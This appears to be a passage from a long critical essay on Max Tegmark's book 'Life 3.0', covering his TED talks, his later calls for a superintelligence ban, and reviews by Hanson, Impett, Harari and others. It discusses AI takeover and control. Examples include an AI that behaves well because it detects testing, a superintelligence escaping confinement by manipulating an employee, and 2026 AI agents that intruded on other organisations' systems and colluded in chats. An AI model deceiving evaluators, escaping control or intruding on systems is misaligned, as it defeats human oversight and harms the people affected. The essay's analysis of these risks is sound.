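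NASA also learned from mistakes, however. After a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967, engineers redesigned the spacecraft. Four crewed flights then tested the equipment before Apollo 11 landed on the moon. This worked because engineers could learn about the moon mission from faults found on the ground or in orbit. AI developers could proceed in stages too, if they can learn enough from the failures of weak systems about how strong ones will fail. But an AI, unlike a rocket, might detect that it's being tested and behave well for that reason.

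*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) describes incidents in 2026 in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. Some industry leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, then called for slower AI development. The Trump administration rejected the idea, and the president told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". People survived these failures, so it was at least possible to learn from them, but the failures didn't lead to the slowdown that Amodei wanted.

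Tegmark then highlighted three of the 23 Asilomar principles: avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, reducing the income inequality that AI creates, and investing much more in AI safety research. On weapons, he cited as an example the biologists and chemists who had pushed for bans on biological and chemical weapons. On inequality, he said that if AI made the world much richer and people still couldn't share the wealth so that everyone was better off, "then shame on us".

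Researchers gave the safety principle mixed support. In the Grace survey, 48 percent wanted society to give higher priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12 percent wanted it to give lower priority. About 70 percent thought Stuart Russell's argument about the dangers of highly advanced AI raised at least a moderately important problem. But only about 8 percent thought working on that problem now was more valuable than working on other problems in the field.

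Tegmark left out the principle on cooperation between AI teams, and such cooperation has since become a central difficulty. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools for a coordinated slowdown. Conitzer treats the decision to let AI improve itself as a game in which another party faces the same choice. Tallinn's rocket analogy, which has a single crew with time to choose a route, would fit better if several crews were racing to launch.

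Tegmark used the West African black rhino to explain why a machine without malice could be dangerous. He said people drove it extinct because they were smarter than the rhinos and had different goals, not because they hated them. The example is a good one, and it may be more worrying than he made it sound, since most people would presumably have preferred the rhinos to survive. Poachers wanted the horns, and everyone else failed to stop them. By the same logic, people could be in danger even if most AIs had good goals. Unlike the rhinos, though, people can try to choose the goals of the AIs they build.

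### Destination: the futures Tegmark rejected

Tegmark called the destination the elephant in the room and said almost nobody talked about it, even at TED. He said most respondents to his reader survey wanted superintelligence, then described several possible futures and rejected all but one.

Some of Tegmark's colleagues liked the book's "enslaved god" scenario, in which people keep a superintelligence under their control. Tegmark objected that absolute power corrupts, so people might not be wise enough to own such a machine. He added that enslaving a superior mind might be wrong, and that the machine might outsmart its owners and break out. Other colleagues didn't mind if AI replaced humanity, as long as the AIs were worthy descendants. Tegmark asked how anyone would know that these descendants had humanity's best values and weren't unconscious zombies, and whether people who didn't want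 to go extinct should have a say.

Some people might dislike both of these futures and prefer to do without such technology. Tegmark told them that low technology was "suicide from a cosmic perspective", because an asteroid, a supervolcano or some other disaster would eventually wipe people out unless they went far beyond today's technology. He favoured friendly AI, which he said could end disease and poverty, and create a pious society for some people and a permanent Burning Man festival for others.

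Tegmark's argument by elimination was incomplete because he moved from "far beyond today's technology" to AGI without considering advanced AI that stops short of it. A future with better medicines, telescopes and spacecraft isn't low-tech, and it might deal with many of the same dangers. In 2022 NASA changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, without AGI. Nobody has an equivalent for supervolcanoes, but Tegmark gave no reason why only AGI could find one. Even if people will eventually need AGI, the asteroid argument doesn't show that they need it soon. Impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happen perhaps once in 100 million years, so waiting a few centuries would add very little risk.

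Tegmark's objections to the other futures also apply to friendly AI. If nobody can tell whether humanity's successors have really adopted human values, the same is true of a friendly AI. An AI that fools its makers would be harder to stop if they had never tried to confine it. Having a society for every taste wouldn't remove the need for politics, because somebody would still have to decide whether children born into the pious society could leave it. Tegmark said that friendly AI could be awesome "if we can do this", but if people can't, his elimination of the other futures leaves them with nothing to aim for.

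### From friendly AI to a ban on superintelligence

Tegmark became less optimistic after the talk. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In his second TED talk, *How to keep AI under control* (Tegmark, 2023), he admitted that he had been wrong in the first, because events had gone even worse than he had warned. He brought back the landscape of tasks and said he was surprised that governments had let AI companies get so far without meaningful regulation. He hadn't called for regulation in the first talk, apart from a ban on weapons. In its description of the new talk, TED predicted superintelligence "within a few years". Tegmark's remedy was still largely technical, a more developed version of the mathematical safety proofs he had suggested to Lex Fridman.

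In a November 2024 speech at the Web Summit in Lisbon, Tegmark argued for tool AI instead of AGI, which he called "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". His 2018 list of options had not included tool AI. His position had also changed since 2017, when he told Science Friday that it was impossible to stop technology. In October 2025 FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for building it. A friendly superintelligence could in principle meet those conditions, so the prohibition would delay the future he had recommended at TED without ruling it out.

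By 2026 Tegmark was describing superintelligence as a rival. In an interview with the physicist Brian Keating, reported in InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей із ролі головних* (2026), he argued that it would be a new species. He defined a species as something that can retain its complexity and copy itself, which is almost exactly how he had defined life in the book. He said intelligent robots could clear land, build factories and make more robots, and asked whether people would still be in charge of the Earth after that, and why they should agree to give up control.

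He also gave a new version of his rhino example, saying that people keep horses because they like them or find them useful, but destroy ants that get in the way. If robots wanted to cover California with data centres and people tried to save their homes, he said, the robots might treat those people as an obstacle. He cited the AI agents involved in a recent intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had found one another in chats, cooperated, quarrelled and suspected each other of cheating. He returned to the subject in November on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in the episode *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*.

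Shorter timelines explain part of this change. When Tegmark thought there might be decades to work out how to give a machine human goals, aiming for friendly AI made sense. With only a few years left and the problem unsolved, the same reasoning favours waiting. But timing doesn't explain why he left tool AI out in 2018, when people could already have pursued it.

Tegmark himself had illustrated a weakness of tool AI in *Life 3.0*. Prometheus is still a tool for programming AI systems, well short of AGI, when the Omega Team launches it. A rule that banned companies from building AGI but let them automate AI research would have allowed the launch.

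## What reviewers and critics said, and how far the book reached

Most reviewers liked *Life 3.0*. Steven Poole wrote in the Telegraph that it and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* stood out among current books on the future of AI, and he praised Tegmark for defining his terms clearly. Penguin Random House quotes the review on its page for the book. Dan Falk, in his Undark review *In 'Life 3.0,' Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*, thought it much more grounded than Tegmark's earlier book on multiple universes, but warned that readers of Bostrom would find some of it familiar. Kirkus Reviews called it "expert but often wildly speculative" and expected most readers to find it irresistible anyway.

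### Could one team take over the world in days?

The economist Robin Hanson thought the book's speculation had very little support. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, he asked why anyone should expect a small team to secretly set off a "foom", a nickname for an intelligence explosion sudden enough to leave every rival behind, as the Omega Team does with Prometheus. Technology has mostly advanced gradually, and the leading teams have usually been only a little ahead. Hanson found four reasons in the book for expecting such an explosion.

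Tegmark suspects that there are simpler ways to build a human-level mind than the one evolution found. He also thinks that if a team found a much faster way to improve its AI and kept it secret for long enough, nobody could catch up. He notes that people have cooperated over ever greater distances as transport and communication have improved, and he expects this to continue. He thinks a world with several superintelligences would be unstable, because an owner who believed theirs was the strongest would be tempted to strike first. He adds that people should be humble about ruling anything out.

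Hanson was "underwhelmed". He saw no reason to give much weight to a suspicion, and he thought the argument about catching up didn't make anyone more likely to find the faster method. He wrote that a slow historical trend towards cooperation hardly implies that one AI will quickly take over, and that rival powers have not usually merged into one.

He also doubted that intelligence is a single general ability that an AI could improve first and apply to particular jobs later. Students mostly learn specific skills, and they struggle to apply a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later, even when they have every reason to try. If people developed general ability first, they would spend their early years on critical thinking and pick up useful skills afterwards.

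A reader of Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, explained his view with an analogy. Someone at the start of the industrial era might have imagined an "ultraproductive factory" that could make any product, including more factories like itself. The number of factories would keep doubling, and their owner would soon take over the world. Such a factory is probably possible in theory, but it couldn't compete with an economy full of specialized ones, which improves itself as a whole in a way no single factory does. The reader thought the same would be true of AI if intelligence was an enormously complex collection of parts. But if a simple, general learning method existed, a single project might get far ahead of all the others.

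Language models have since provided evidence for a simple, general method. Developers train one network to predict text, and it learns to translate, write software and summarize contracts without anyone building a separate part for each job. Hanson could reply that these models don't transfer skills much better than his students do, but have read examples of nearly everything. That would help explain why they need so much more text and hardware than Prometheus did.

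But a simple method hasn't let one project get far ahead of the others, because all the projects have it. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, two months before *Life 3.0* came out. Another reader of Hanson's blog had made the general point that if people can already describe the algorithm, it can't be the secret that gives one team a big lead.

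Leading developers also need more computing power than the Omegas could ever have hidden. *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026) considers the possibility that a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 will slow progress more than expected. The race is still close, and Johnson (2026), in *Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'*, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others trying to outdo one another.

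AI does now carry out part of AI research, as Tegmark expected. The METR estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, is a large effect, though far smaller than anything in the Prometheus story. What matters for Hanson's argument is how much further the acceleration goes. If a rival follows the same path as the leader after a delay, the leader's advantage is

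advantage = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If the rival is six months behind and AI ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If ability doubled every month, the leader would be 64 times as capable. If it doubled every eight hours, as the Omegas' money did, a delay of one week would make the leader about two million times as capable. There is no agreed unit for ability, and the formula holds only if the rival can't steal the leader's work and neither runs short of hardware. But it shows why companies that are close together today might not stay close if AI took over most of the research.

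Hanson accepts that growth could become very fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expects that, sometime in the next few centuries, the world economy may start doubling every few months instead of every 15 years. He expects the whole economy to speed up this way, after a transition of about a decade. His side of the debate has also gained support among AI safety researchers. *Foom & Doom 1*, which still predicts a sudden takeoff, reports that other researchers now ask one another, "lol, can you believe that some people used to believe that?"

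A slow takeoff with many rivals wouldn't necessarily be safe. In the discussion under his review, Hanson argued that if each superintelligence had only a small share of the world's power, the rest of the world could limit the damage from any that went wrong. He assumed "the usual case in history", in which one small part of the world can't destroy the whole. A reader replied that there are more ways to destroy something as complex as a human body than to protect it. Hanson's assumption would fail if, for example, one AI could design a pathogen faster than all the others could develop and distribute a vaccine.

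Hanson also made Tegmark sound more certain than he was. He summed up the book's conclusion as "we probably face extinction" unless people quickly solve ethics, computer security and much else. Tegmark gave no such probability, and he called the fast takeoff and the single winner controversial. Tegmark told Ask A Biologist that he had written the Prometheus story for chapter four, and that his editor suggested moving it to the front. Because the book opens with 19 pages about a world takeover, readers could understandably think that is its subject.

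### Does intelligence need a body?

Leonardo Impett, who reviewed the book for New Left Review in 2018, accepted Tegmark's computer science but rejected the conclusions he drew from it. Tegmark relies on universality, Turing's result that different machines can perform the same computations, and adds that engineers can build any logic circuit out of one simple component, the NAND gate. Impett thought Tegmark had moved too easily from these facts to the idea of an intelligence that needs only an internet connection. He wrote that "universality and disembodiment are unrelated". Turing's proof doesn't help explain how a machine could learn that glass breaks. Impett wrote that many AI researchers would doubt that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter, without touching things and interfering with them.

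The logical point still stands, but the doubt about text looks much weaker now, because models that learned mostly from text can explain why a glass breaks when it falls off a table, prove theorems, and write working software.

The models still relied on bodies indirectly, because they learned from text written by people who had touched and dropped things. Developers also made models better at programming by letting them run code and learn from the results, which is a way of interfering with things inside a computer. AI learned advanced mathematics decades sooner than the researchers surveyed in 2016 had forecast, while robots took longer than forecast to learn to fold laundry, so bodies may matter a lot for some abilities and very little for others.

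Tegmark was more interested in what a machine could do without a body. He said he wrote the Prometheus story because people were fixated on robots, whose hinges and motors are old technology. In the story, Prometheus has no body and the Omegas act for it.

### Capitalism, Musk and the institute

Impett also complained that *Life 3.0* contains more about the structure of the Milky Way than about how machine learning works, "never mind the role these systems play in global capitalism". He placed Tegmark in a line of physicists who popularize science, and said the AI safety movement also included wealthy industrialists and hadn't arisen naturally among worried engineers. If that's right, those who set its agenda may have had less reason to ask about the power technology companies already held.

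Tegmark did address the present, though. Falk describes his discussion of robot judges, which could read thousands of documents in a moment. Unlike the human judges in an Israeli study Tegmark cites, they wouldn't give harsher verdicts before lunch. Tegmark acknowledges that such systems can absorb prejudices from their training data, and he thinks defendants deserve to know why they were convicted. He also worried about who would own the machines. In Davey's transcript, he imagines owning all the AI technology himself and refusing to share anything, which would cause mass starvation.

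Tegmark proposed that governments respond to unemployment by taxing the new wealth and giving everyone an income. Kirkus called his solutions "a stretch", and Hanson pointed out that he doesn't consider which level of government would pay, or whether it could tax the assets that were still valuable once AI did most of the work. If those assets belonged to companies in a few countries, governments elsewhere would have many unemployed people to support and little to tax. Tegmark admitted on the podcast that even rich countries disagreed about sharing wealth, with more resistance to taxes and safety nets in the United States than in western Europe.

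The later history of AI gives Impett's complaint some support. Johnson, rereading the debate in 2026, thought the book's main questions were still highly relevant but found the Asilomar principles "somewhat naive". He compared them to United Nations rulings that much of the world ignores, and thought that competition between companies and countries was deciding AI's course. New Left Review has also published a more respectful account of the technology, *Unlearning Machines*, which argues that the left's habit of pointing to the labour and resources behind AI "falls somewhat flat" now that a machine can follow instructions in ordinary language. It recommends that the left dread the technology rather than dismiss it.

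Brian Keating, the physicist who interviewed Tegmark again in 2026, reviewed the book for Physics Today (2018). He found its case for caution persuasive but disliked its "hagiography of Musk", the many plugs for funding FLI, and the photographs and lists of people who had discussed AI over dinner after workshops. Musk had given FLI $10 million, so readers had good reason to want Tegmark to keep more distance from him. In the Arizona interview, Tegmark defended Musk as a "very optimistic visionary" and said journalists made him sound gloomy because fear sells. The donation makes Tegmark a poor judge of Musk, though it doesn't make Tegmark's arguments wrong.

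### Can politics act on this scale?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari agreed with Tegmark that AI would probably matter more than anything else in the 21st century, but doubted that anyone would act on it. His Guardian review also ran in Gulf News as *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*. Harari argued that it hardly mattered when philosophers spent thousands of years disagreeing about consciousness and free will, but engineers designing a self-driving car can't wait for them to finish, and investors are even less patient. Tegmark was also asking political systems that barely manage to plan for decades to consider millennia. Harari expected politicians worried about terrorism, shareholders worried about quarterly revenue and marketing experts to make the decisions.

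Tegmark saw the large scale as an advantage. On the FLI podcast he complained that politicians promise to increase something by 5 percent, and contrasted this with Kennedy's moon speech. He hoped that people who thought about billions of habitable planets would stop quibbling over "a piece of sand". He also noted that people already discussed what climate change would do in 100 years. That comparison supports Harari's view at least as much, since governments have discussed the climate for decades and still struggle to agree on what to do.

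But politicians don't need to think about millennia to regulate AI. If AGI might arrive within decades, they only need to care about their own voters' children. Harari's prediction about motives has held up better than his worry about scale. When some industry leaders asked for slower development in 2026, the Trump administration refused because it wanted to win a race, a motive that didn't depend on any view about the future of the galaxy.

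Harari also thought Tegmark had paid too little attention to what happens before superintelligence. He argued that fairly crude AI, combined with biotechnology, could learn to predict people's feelings and manipulate their desires. Once an algorithm could predict people better than they could predict themselves, elections and free markets would become obsolete, and the result might be "apocalypse by shopping". Elections and markets have not become obsolete, and chatbots learned from text to hold persuasive conversations, without biotechnology. He was right, though, that a machine doesn't have to be superintelligent to influence people. Tegmark could have agreed, since the Omegas take power largely by running news channels that voters trust.

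### Listing futures without choosing one

Rose complained that Tegmark neither refuted nor championed most of his possible futures, which made the exercise "seem divorced from reality". Clegg (2017) found the long list of scenarios dull and compared futurology to hearing about someone else's dream. But the Times reviewer, whom Penguin Random House quotes, praised Tegmark for letting readers make up their own minds.

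Tegmark didn't choose a future because he thought knowing how to build AI gives nobody special authority on how people should live. That's a good reason not to champion one, but he should still have refuted the implausible ones. In the libertarian utopia, for example, superintelligences keep respecting the property of far weaker people. That is a prediction about how machines would behave, and a scientist who has studied the question can say it looks unlikely without telling anyone what to value.

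Tegmark did describe pitfalls in these futures, and Ariel Conn told him that each future sounded nice until she reached them. But he didn't say which pitfalls were fatal or how likely each future was. Eight months later, at TED, he rejected several of the futures and recommended friendly AI, so he evidently came to think he could say more.

### Asking for controls that may not work

Publishers Weekly wrote that Tegmark's call for strong controls on AI "sits awkwardly" beside his admission that controlling a superintelligence would be almost impossible. Johnson describes a later chapter in which Tegmark shows this difficulty by retelling the Prometheus story so that the machine escapes, partly by simulating an employee's dead wife.

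There's no contradiction if the controls come first. If nobody could control a machine after it was built, that would be a strong reason to work on its goals beforehand, as Tegmark recommended. It would be an even stronger reason not to build the machine until that work had succeeded, which he began campaigning for several years later.

Hanson, by contrast, objected to Tegmark's case for precaution. Tegmark had argued against relying on trial and error by pointing out that society spends more on the safety of nuclear reactors than on the safety of mousetraps. Hanson thought this was a particularly bad example, because excessive regulation had arguably killed nuclear power. He was also sceptical of a ban on autonomous weapons. Governments rarely ban military technology, he wrote, so campaigners would need to show that these weapons were unusually harmful and that a ban would be unusually easy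 to enforce. Tegmark argued that the weapons would be cheap and need no rare materials, which supports the claim that they are unusually harmful but makes easy enforcement less plausible.

### Sales, endorsements and views

LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2017) shows *Life 3.0* entering the list at number 11, on sales up to 2 September 2017, four days after publication, and falling to number 15 the following week. The book then dropped off the list. By June 2026, TED's page for the 2018 talk showed 1,663,696 plays. These figures measure attention rather than agreement, and a play doesn't show that someone watched to the end.

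The endorsements are only slightly more informative. Musk called the book a "compelling guide to the challenges and choices" ahead, and Stephen Hawking wrote that it would help readers join "the most important conversation of our time". Neither said in his endorsement whether he believed in a fast takeoff or which future he wanted. Several endorsers also had ties to FLI. Musk had funded FLI, Hawking had signed its 2015 open letter, and Jaan Tallinn, whom the publisher's page describes only as a co-founder of Skype, had also co-founded the institute. The publisher chose its extracts carefully too, shortening Publishers Weekly's "exhilarating, demoralizing primer" to "Exhilarating".

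Barack Obama had no such tie, and The Independent lists *Life 3.0* among his favourite books of 2018. But he didn't pick only books he agreed with. He also read Patrick Deneen's *Why Liberalism Failed* that year and said he disagreed with most of its conclusions.
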